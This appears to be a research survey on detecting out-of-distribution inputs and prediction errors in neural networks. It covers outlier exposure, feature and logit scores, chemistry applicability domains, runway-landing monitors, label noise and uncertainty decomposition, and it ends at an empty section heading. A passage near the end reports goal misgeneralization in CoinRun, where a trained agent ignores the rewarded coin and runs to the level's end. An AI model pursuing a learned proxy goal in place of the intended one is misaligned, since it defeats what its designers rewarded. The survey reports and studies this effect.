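$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), u gives every class the probability 1/K, and α sets the weight of the outliers. A network that minimises this loss exactly gives class k the probability

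$$\hat p(k \mid x) = w(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + \alpha\, p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

The weight w is close to 1 for inputs that look nothing like the outliers and falls as the resemblance grows. With ten classes, a doubtful photograph with a top class probability of 55% keeps a confidence of 55% if w is 1. A clear photograph with a top class probability of 95% but some resemblance to the outliers, so that w is 0.5, gets a confidence of only 52.5% and ranks below the doubtful one.

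Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the general effect. A method that separates in-distribution from OOD inputs treats all in-distribution inputs alike, whether the network gets them right or wrong, and this compresses the confidence of right and wrong answers into a narrower range. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the confidence distributions of right and wrong answers overlapped more with OOD detection methods than with ordinary training and the softmax baseline. That combination also detected errors better in most of their tests.

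### The questions behind the scores

In a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores are also poorly suited to detecting OOD inputs. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance instead measure how far the input's features lie from those seen in training, and logit-based scores such as softmax or energy measure how uncertain the network is about which label to give. Li and colleagues see no simple fix, because a network can learn to separate its own classes without learning what distinguishes them from everything else.

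In the simplest case, their network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Another small network, trained on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence it had for real trucks.

Li and colleagues measured how much information the features contain in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network and each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on the network's features for both in-distribution and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. Unlike a normal detector, the oracle had seen examples of the kind of OOD images it had to detect. It still could not separate the harder sets cleanly, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. However, this limit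 applies only to linear classifiers on the last layer's features. A more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.

They also found that many of the features are irrelevant to the task. When they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular OOD dataset from in-distribution data, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions differed between datasets. For one of the networks, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000, worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

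Logit-based scores do not reliably distinguish doubtful inputs from unfamiliar ones, as at x = 0. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the correct label is often unclear even though the photographs come from the same source as the network's training data. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a failure of novelty detection, but it may not be a failure of error detection, because the network's answer is more likely to count as wrong when a photograph has several possible labels. Chow's rule would often refuse such photographs too.

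They also have the weakness shown at x = 6. Photographs of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, received confidence values similar to those of ordinary ImageNet images. Averaged over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax and above 60% for the other logit-based scores, so most OOD images passed as familiar.

Li and colleagues found the same in language. They tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96.3%. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 was about 95% for every logit-based score. However, SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may well have been right on many of the accepted pairs, all of which FPR95 counts as misses.

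### Training on outliers, and the limits of scale

One response is to show the network some outliers during training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. It also made the network misclassify more images from the classes it was trained on. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10 points under covariate shift, which here meant corrupted copies of the test images and photographs of the same classes from other collections.

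Adding a "none of these" class has a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Other researchers favour epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little data, because they expect it to grow with distance from the training set. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks to nothing as familiar data accumulate, although OOD inputs still exist. They estimated it for the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. Their objection holds for a simple last layer, but not for every model. In the earlier brightness example, the plain rule and the rule that reverses for bright pictures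 agree on every dark picture, so even unlimited dark pictures would not reduce the uncertainty about bright ones.

Larger networks do better, but progress is slow. The largest network tested was a version of DINOv2, pretrained without labels on images from across the internet. Its oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle. With the softmax baseline, it accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar at the FPR95 threshold, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted 77%.

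### Whether pretraining and known outliers answer the objection

An obvious objection to Li and colleagues is that few engineers today start from a network trained only on its own classes, and that engineers often know some of the outliers to expect. Li and colleagues partly agree. They recommend extensive pretraining for anyone who uses a supervised network for OOD detection, and they accept adding a class for outliers when its examples represent the OOD inputs the network will receive.

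*Beyond the Class Subspace* suggests why pretraining might help. When all the training data come from a single domain, training on labels compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. The paper counters this by training the network to reproduce some of the suppressed structure from a frozen DINOv2 model.

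The information is often present even without such help. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested signals based on how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers detected them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The difference varied. When résumés were left out of a document classifier's training, the linear classifier reached 0.99 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.88. When newsgroup posts about Mac hardware were left out of a text classifier's training, the linear classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors without labels reached 0.51 to 0.60.

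These results support the reply when the outliers are known in advance. An engineer who expects résumés among the invoices can collect some and train a detector for them. The results give less support to a monitor meant to catch unexpected inputs, because the labelled classifier was trained on examples of the class it was tested on.

The gains from pretraining need the same caution. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection with the softmax baseline generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. But among the most accurate networks, those pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, with hardly any difference in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already seen the kinds of objects that the test counted as unfamiliar.

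## How often an unfamiliar input is an error

Even if a monitor recognised every unfamiliar input, its alarms would coincide with errors only as often as the model errs on such inputs. That rate can be 100%, or no higher than the model's usual error rate.

### Where novelty tracks error

A classifier is wrong on every input from a class that was not in its training data, because the correct label is not one of its possible outputs, so each correct novelty alarm for a new class also identifies an error.

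The error rate usually rises as images become more damaged. Dario and colleagues tested their runway-finding network on copies of the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The network erred on 20% of the unaltered images. With random noise it erred on 32%, 60% and 82% as the noise grew stronger, and with an out-of-focus blur on 25%, 42% and 62%. The error rate rose with strength for all five corruptions, but it rose far less for some than for others. In the thickest fog it was 29%.

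Chemists have for decades treated distance from the training data as a warning that a model's prediction may be wrong. Many of their models, called quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, use a molecule's structure to predict how strongly it will act on a biological target. The applicability domain of such a model is the region around its training molecules where chemists trust its predictions. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, looked for quantities that would distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones in 20 in-house datasets from the drug company Merck. They found two useful ones, the similarity of a new molecule to its nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules more similar to it than some cutoff.

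The usual measure is Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small fragments that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If the molecules have 40 and 50 fragments and share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

Newer tests often find the same pattern. *Prediction and mechanistic analysis of drug-induced liver injury (DILI)* sorted drugs by their average similarity to the five nearest training molecules. The model classified 65% correctly when similarity was below 0.2, 89% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and all of them when it was above 0.5. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.26 for the quarter of test molecules least similar to the training set, and 0.49,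 0.73 and 0.75 for the successively more similar quarters. It was zero for the 76 molecules outside the applicability domain.

Errors do not always rise much as inputs become less familiar. In *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*, discarding the 75% of molecules least similar to the training set reduced the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction*, which concerns a family of fluorine compounds, divided its test molecules into quarters by similarity to the training set and found an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76 in each. But the benchmark deliberately excluded near relatives of the test molecules from the training data, so the quarters differed less than they otherwise would have. Most known PFAS lie further from the training set than any molecule tested, so the result does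 not show how accurate predictions would be for them.

Similarity to the training data can also fail to reflect a change that affects accuracy. The liver-injury model's predictions were correct for only 67% of the drugs in a separate set from the US Food and Drug Administration, although those drugs were about as similar to the training molecules as the drugs in the main test set.

Distance from the training data predicts error fairly well in chemistry partly because it compares molecular fragments, which strongly affect properties such as potency. A molecule that closely resembles a potent drug is probably potent too. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, by Variational AI, which sells drug-design software, found that prediction error grew with distance for every QSAR method tested. But an image classifier's probability for the correct ImageNet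 class did not correlate with the pixel distance to the nearest training image. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to share a pattern of light and dark, but one may show a cat and the other an electric fan.

### Groups of predictions and single predictions

Even where distance tracks error well on average, it can be a poor guide to one prediction. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, studied this for materials. They describe each training material by a list of features, place a small bump of probability at its position, and add up the bumps. A new material x gets the distance

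$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any training material}}$$

The distance is 0 in the most crowded region and 1 where no bump reaches.

One study paired four types of model with five datasets and counted a prediction as bad if its error was larger than the average error of always guessing the mean. When predictions were grouped by distance from the training data, a distance threshold separated the good groups from the bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 pairings. Each threshold was chosen on the same groups it was scored on, which makes the result look better than it is. Single predictions were harder to separate. In seven of the 20 pairings, the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall accepted practically every prediction. This is partly because a model that knows nothing about a material will sometimes guess close to the right value by chance.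 *ToxLens* (2026), a study of models that predict whether molecules are toxic, found that average AUROC rose from 0.77 for the quarter of molecules least similar to the training data to 0.86 for the most similar quarter. It also warns against treating this as a rule for each molecule.

### New elements that are not new to the model

People often decide which inputs count as unfamiliar, and their choice may not match what is unfamiliar to the model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which a whole family of materials was missing from the training data. Some tests left out every compound containing one chemical element, and others left out every crystal with one type of symmetry. The models then predicted the missing materials' formation energy, which is the energy gained or lost when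 a compound forms from its elements.

Most of these tests were easy. On the largest set of element tests described in detail, a neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the missing elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unseen element would have raised mostly false alarms, though it would have been right about hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, for which the predictions were poor.

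To explain the difference, Li, Rubungo and colleagues mapped the materials by the network's internal features and measured how densely the training materials covered each region. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell in well-covered regions. The network represents an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so its representation of magnesium is similar to those of elements in the training data. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the covered regions, where R² was close to zero. The few oxygen compounds inside had an R² above 0.9.

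So novelty in the model's features predicted error much better than chemical novelty did, though some materials in regions dense with training data still had large errors. Adding more familiar data did not fix the hard cases either. When the training data contained no hydrogen compounds, increasing it from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

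### Where "unfamiliar" should begin

In photographs, there is often no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images at each of the four brightness levels tested by Guérin and colleagues. At the accuracies they measured, the network makes 63 errors on the originals and 196, 448 and 621 on the copies brightened by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a total of 1,328. If a flawless detector flags every image at or above the level chosen as the start of "unfamiliar", the network is wrong on 42% of flagged images when that level is factor 2, 53% when it is factor 3 and 62% when it is factor 4.

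| Unfamiliar from | Alarms | Errors caught | Correct answers lost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 2 | 3,000 | 1,265 | 1,735 | 42% | 95% |
| Factor 3 | 2,000 | 1,069 | 931 | 53% | 80% |
| Factor 4 | 1,000 | 621 | 379 | 62% | 47% |

In every row, the detector judges brightness correctly but is poor at detecting errors. If the threshold is set early, most of the answers it flags and discards are right. If it is set late, it misses half the errors. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones, because both occur at every brightness level.

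Guérin and colleagues cite a result that, in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images. Taken literally, then, the definition makes only the training images unambiguously familiar. Asking people to label the odd images doesn't solve the problem, because the network may still be right about an image that people find strange. The one unambiguous definition Guérin and colleagues offer is that a set of images is out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But that definition depends on the model and applies to whole sets, so it can't be used to decide whether to reject an individual image.

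### A flawless detector judged by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues used a simulation to test the same question on a wider range of shifts. Their familiar data came from three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a related collection with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets, of which three were collections of other classes, three were altered copies (brightened, blurred and pixelated) and three were sets of adversarial attacks. They ran every pairing with two network designs, for a total of 54 tests. In each test, the simulated detector flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones.

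Its median recall was below 0.93 for new classes, and it did worse on altered copies and adversarial attacks. Even the figure for new classes overstates the recall to expect in most systems, because these tests contain far more unfamiliar images than most systems would meet. For example, a network might err on 7.5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,750 errors, and the detector catches the 10,000 on new classes, a recall of 93%. If only 100 of 10,000 images belong to new classes, the network makes about 842 errors and the same detector catches 100, a recall of 12%.

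Novelty tests could still help in choosing between monitors if the monitor that is best at spotting novelty were also best at spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues checked this with six real monitors across the 54 tests. Four used the logits: the softmax baseline, the energy score, and versions of both that first cap unusually high activations (a method called ReAct). The other two, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the features. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain all the training features and rejects whatever falls outside them.

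The monitors ranked differently when they were scored on catching errors than when they were scored on detecting novelty. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting novelty. The gain from capping activations was also easier to see in the error results. A team that chose its monitor from novelty results alone could easily have missed the one that caught the most errors.

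Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor only on training images that the network classifies correctly. One of their CIFAR-10 networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Such images tend to have unusual features, so including them widens the range that an Outside-the-Box monitor treats as normal and lets more errors pass. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple version of this monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals. The gain is small but consistent across the tests, and it requires only a check of the training labels. The change also means that the monitor learns the features of images the network gets right, rather than those of the training data as a whole.

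### The price of a quieter alarm

Fitting a monitor only to correct answers is an older idea. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were active for each correctly classified training image, giving each class a list of known on-off patterns. The monitor raised a warning when a new image's pattern was not on the list for its predicted class. To reduce the number of warnings, they also accepted patterns that differed from a listed one in up to γ neurons.

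On German traffic signs, a monitor built only for the stop sign gave warnings on 33% of images at γ = 0, and 10% of those warnings were real errors. At γ = 3, it gave warnings on 4.6% of images, and 55% of those were real errors. That is a strong signal, since the network misclassified only about 3% of images overall. However, the sample was probably tiny. All the published percentages fit a set of 240 images, which would mean eight errors among 79 warnings at γ = 0 and six among 11 at γ = 3. Raising γ from 0 to 3 would then have removed 66 false alarms but missed two more errors.

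Their results on handwritten digits, from a larger test set, are less favorable. The network misclassified 1.19% of the digits. Multiplying the share of images that caused a warning by the share of warnings that were errors, then dividing by that 1.19%, gives the share of mistakes the monitor found. At γ = 0 it found 69% of them, though nine in ten warnings were false alarms. At γ = 2 a third of the warnings were real errors, but the monitor found only 16% of the mistakes. Cheng and colleagues stress how seldom the monitor would disturb a working system, which matters for a car that has to keep driving, but the car's safety also depends on how many mistakes the monitor finds.

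### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

By 2026, Dario and colleagues were treating unfamiliar inputs as only one of three things to watch for. Their runway-finding network is meant to work under stated operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. These include clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, with the roll angle, for example, within 10 degrees of level. An input can violate those conditions, or satisfy them and still be unlike the training data, or be familiar in every respect and still lead to an error. Dario and colleagues assign a separate monitor to each:

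- The conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone, using other sensors than the camera.
- The novelty monitor compares four simple properties of the image, such as its brightness, with their range in training.
- The error monitor examines the network's last-layer values for each runway it reports and rejects those outside boxes drawn around the values of correct training detections.

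Under this scheme, a score computed from the network's features or logits counts as an error monitor, even if its inventors called it a novelty detector. Dario and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether an alarm from such a score came from an odd input or from odd processing of a normal one, so they want these scores evaluated against whether the network was right.

The table gives results for the 2,212 unaltered test images. An image counts as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one.

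| Monitors in use | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejections that were errors | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 19.1% | 20% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Error | 10.6% | 20% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and error | 27.7% | 37% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but three unrelated alarms with the same individual catch rates would together catch about 51%. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Dario and colleagues' view that the monitors complement each other. The last column is more informative because it shows that adding the novelty monitor to the other two rejected another 13% of all images without changing the error rate on the accepted ones. An aircraft that rejected 41% of the images would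 still be wrong on about 18% of the rest.

The conditions monitor is no use on the corrupted copies, because the damage leaves the aircraft's recorded position unchanged. Fog lies outside the stated operating conditions, but the dataset has no weather readings for the monitor to check. The other two monitors behaved very differently from each other.

| Images | Network wrong | Novelty monitor rejected | Of these, errors | Error monitor rejected | Of these, errors |
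|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 22% | 13% | 40% |
| Thick fog | 29% | 95% | 30% | 17% | 47% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 17% | 36% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 82% | 13% | 36% |

Under heavy noise, rejecting everything is the right policy, and the novelty monitor does this without using any information about the network. Elsewhere, its rejection rate had little to do with the network's error rate. It rejected nearly every image in thick fog, where the network was wrong on 29%, but only a fifth of the images with frosted-glass blur, where the network was wrong on 39%. It detected some kinds of damage very well but did not identify which damaged images the network would get wrong. Within any one row, its rejections contained errors at about the same rate as random rejections would, or at a lower rate.

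The error monitor performed better in fog but poorly under heavy noise, where it accepted 87% of the images although the network was wrong on most of them. Most of the images it rejected were ones the network had right. This is probably because the monitor can examine only the runways the network reports. If noise hides the runway completely, the network reports nothing, so the monitor has nothing to reject.

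Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the conditions monitor first, the novelty monitor next and the error monitor last, so that the error monitor receives only fairly normal images. They accept the novelty monitor's many false alarms on damaged images because such damage is rare in practice. False alarms are harder to excuse on the ordinary images, where the three monitors together needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with such monitors is not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

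## Errors on familiar-looking inputs

On ordinary runway images, Dario and colleagues' novelty monitor missed 80% of the network's errors, all on images it rated as normal. A finer novelty score might have caught some of them, but many errors have little to do with unfamiliarity. The correct answer may be unclear even to a person, the training labels may be wrong, or the model may rely on a cue that merely correlated with the right answer in training. Policies can also fail because the demonstrations conflict or the observation leaves out something important.

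### Inputs with more than one defensible answer

Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9. If people who write one such shape mean 4 half the time and 9 the other half, any classifier will get about half of these digits wrong. Adding more of them to the training data lowers the shape's novelty score but leaves the error rate at about 50%. The same problem occurs with the ImageNet photographs that Li and colleagues studied, which each show several objects.

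Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the data and that more examples of the same kind cannot remove it. More examples do reduce epistemic uncertainty. A common way to measure both uses an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data. The calculation relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have 50% each. If p_m stands for the class probabilities from member m of an ensemble of M networks, and p̄ for their average, then

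$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. The epistemic part is the remainder, which equals the mutual information between the answer y and the member m. It measures how much knowing which member gave the answer helps to predict it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in OOD detection, selective prediction and active learning (choosing which examples to label next).

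Here is the split for two members and two classes:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average is the same in every row, so the softmax baseline gives the same score. That may be enough for detecting errors, because the averaged prediction is 50/50 in all three cases. Whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement between members or is shared by them matters more for deciding what to do next. More training data would probably resolve a disagreement between two members that are each certain of a different answer, but it would not help two members that agree on 50/50.

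*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty is higher where training data are sparse, and aleatoric uncertainty is higher where data are dense but their labels conflict. A novelty score is lowest in those dense regions, so it misses the uncertainty that comes from conflicting labels.

### Experiments with ambiguous digits

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used a single network instead of an ensemble. They measured ambiguity by the entropy of the network's softmax probabilities and novelty by feature density. To get the density, they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each class, summed these distributions weighted by class size, and evaluated the sum at the new input's features.

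To test the scores, they made ambiguous versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They blended a generative model's internal codes for two different digits and turned the blend back into an image. An ensemble of digit classifiers then supplied several plausible labels for each image and helped filter out junk images. They mixed 60,000 of these ambiguous digits with the 60,000 ordinary training digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images.

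On all three networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained, softmax entropy separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of only 83% to 84%, because many ambiguous digits also had high entropy. Feature density reached 99.9% on a modified ResNet-18, but only 89% on a VGG-16 and 71% on the small LeNet. They attribute these lower scores to feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar images onto the features of familiar ones. Their ResNet-18 resists this with residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances.

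Even on the ResNet-18, feature density did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones. Half the training images were ambiguous, so ambiguous digits also lie in dense regions, and a monitor that used density alone would accept nearly all of them. The method therefore rejects low-density inputs first, then uses entropy to identify ambiguous inputs among the rest.

Mukhoti and colleagues also used the scores to choose which images to label next, from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labelled images. Choosing by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy but their labels are uninformative.

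Digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, and feature density performed much worse on harder images. For two ResNets trained on ImageNet, with difficult images from other classes as the unfamiliar set, feature density had AUROCs of 59% and 63%, while softmax entropy was at chance.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the images in a ten-class collection at random. Among photographs of ships, 60% still have the label "ship", and each of the other nine labels has about 4%. A network that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer, "ship", with 60% confidence. Now suppose annotators call 90% of coyotes wolves. The network answers "wolf" with 90% confidence and is wrong about every coyote. If coyotes are common in the training data, their novelty scores are low, so neither novelty nor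 softmax confidence gives a warning.

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 novelty scores on 396 image classifiers, most of them trained on data with real or simulated labeling mistakes. Even when only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell by more than 5%. Random mistakes harmed novelty detection more than systematic ones at the same rate, probably because they lower the network's confidence on all familiar inputs. The labeling mistakes that most harm novelty detection are therefore not the ones that most harm the classifier's answers.

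Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also checked whether the scores could distinguish the classifiers' mistakes on familiar images from unfamiliar images. The softmax baseline had a median AUROC of about 50%, however accurate the classifier was. Only four of the 20 scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, had a median of 60% or more. They count the softmax result as a weakness in novelty detection, but also ask whether such a score would do better as a failure detector. It probably would, because a monitor meant to catch errors should flag both familiar mistakes and images of new classes, and doesn't need to tell them apart. The distance scores depend less on the classifier's prediction, so they held up better against label noise but can easily miss a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

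Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, found that combining existing noise-resistant training methods with existing novelty scores was not enough to solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs after training on noisy labels. Their own method, which corrects the training loss for label noise and separates the main structure of the features from sparse disturbances, detected unfamiliar inputs better, particularly when many labels were wrong.

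### Wrong labels in the test data

If a test label is wrong, the label recording whether the model failed on that input can be wrong too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong test labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a model's predicted probabilities and flagged suspicious labels. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where only a sample was judged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

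The average label error rate was at least 3.3%. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet's validation images and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are lower bounds because the workers saw only labels that the algorithm had flagged.

Some of the 2,916 wrong ImageNet labels are ambiguous cases. Most workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of them, saw both the given label and the algorithm's suggestion in the picture for 597, and saw neither for 293. There was no majority for the other 598.

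Wrong test labels distort a monitor's measured recall more as models improve. A CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 recorded errors on 10,000 test images, and the 54 known wrong labels can account for at most 9% of them. At 99% accuracy there are only 100 recorded errors, and more than half could be correct answers scored as wrong. A monitor that rightly accepts those answers has lower measured recall than one that rejects them.

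Wrong labels can also hide real errors when a network reproduces the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger networks agreed with the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in training but does not determine it. The Waterbirds dataset tests for shortcuts with pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The background usually matches the bird in the training pictures, so a network can score well by relying on it and may then call a duck in front of a forest a land bird. The network has seen both ducks and forests in training, but rarely together.

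In the benchmark from *When to Trust a PFN*, the Mahalanobis distance rarely flagged the harmful shift in Waterbirds. The softmax baseline always flagged it, perhaps because the bird and the background supported different answers, which lowered the model's confidence.

The best-known example in a learned policy comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by rewarding it only for reaching a coin. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities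 under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

Langosco and colleagues describe the changed levels as out-of-distribution, which fits the definition used so far because no training level had a coin in the middle. Otherwise the levels are mostly ordinary. The game generates a new layout for every level, so the agent saw unfamiliar arrangements of walls and enemies throughout training, and the coin looks the same as before. A novelty score that compares whole images could easily rate a changed level as no more novel than any other new layout. A score computed on the agent's own features might do no better, because training gave the agent little reason to represent the coin separately from the end of the level.

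In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent still got the coin in 59% of levels where it was misplaced. A perfect novelty detector would flag every such level, so only 41% of its alarms would coincide with a missed coin. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of these levels, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins by accident on the way to the end.

More varied training largely removes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the reward's position over a large region before the agent stopped heading for the usual corner.

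Policies can also learn shortcuts based on features other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training data do not determine whether colour or shape should matter, so whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted.

### Conflicting demonstrations and hidden information

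Conflicting demonstrations can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the policy learns from them. Suppose half the drivers in a training set pass a tree on the left and half on the right. A policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average steering angle and drives straight into the tree. The scene is familiar, and every member of an ensemble would learn the same average, so their disagreement would be close to zero. A policy that outputs probabilities instead learns 50% left and 50% right, which gives an entropy of 1 bit even though both actions are safe.

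The training examples nearest to an input can reveal conflicting demonstrations. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) treats disagreement among these neighbours as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, and a large distance from all of them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. When a policy has to steer around a tree, for example, five of the ten nearest demonstrations might go left and five right. This disagreement correctly warns of an error if the policy averages the demonstrations and steers into the tree, but it is a false alarm if the policy picks one side.

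A policy can act wrongly on a familiar input because the input lacks information it needs, and no policy limited to that input can avoid these errors. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup from one of two closed drawers. The demonstrator knew which drawer held the cup, but the robot's camera can't see inside. The same image appears in training with both actions, so the best possible policy fails half the time, even though the image's novelty score is as low as it can be. Adding a sensor that could locate the cup would help, but more demonstrations would not. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which many researchers call irreducible. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that people often have information the model lacks, which is why a human can help with some ambiguous inputs but not others.

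### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated in practice

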